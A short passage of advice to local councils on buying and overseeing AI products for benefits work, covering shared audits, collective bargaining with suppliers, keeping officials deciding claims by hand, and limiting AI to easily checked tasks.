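Councils that use the same product can pool their tests and audits, as long as each also checks how the product handles its own local rules. They would also bargain better as a group, since a supplier has little reason to rewrite its contract for one small customer. A council with only two benefits officials can have both still decide some claims by hand every week. If it cannot manage that, it would be wiser to limit AI to tasks where an official can quickly see a mistake, such as shortening a letter.
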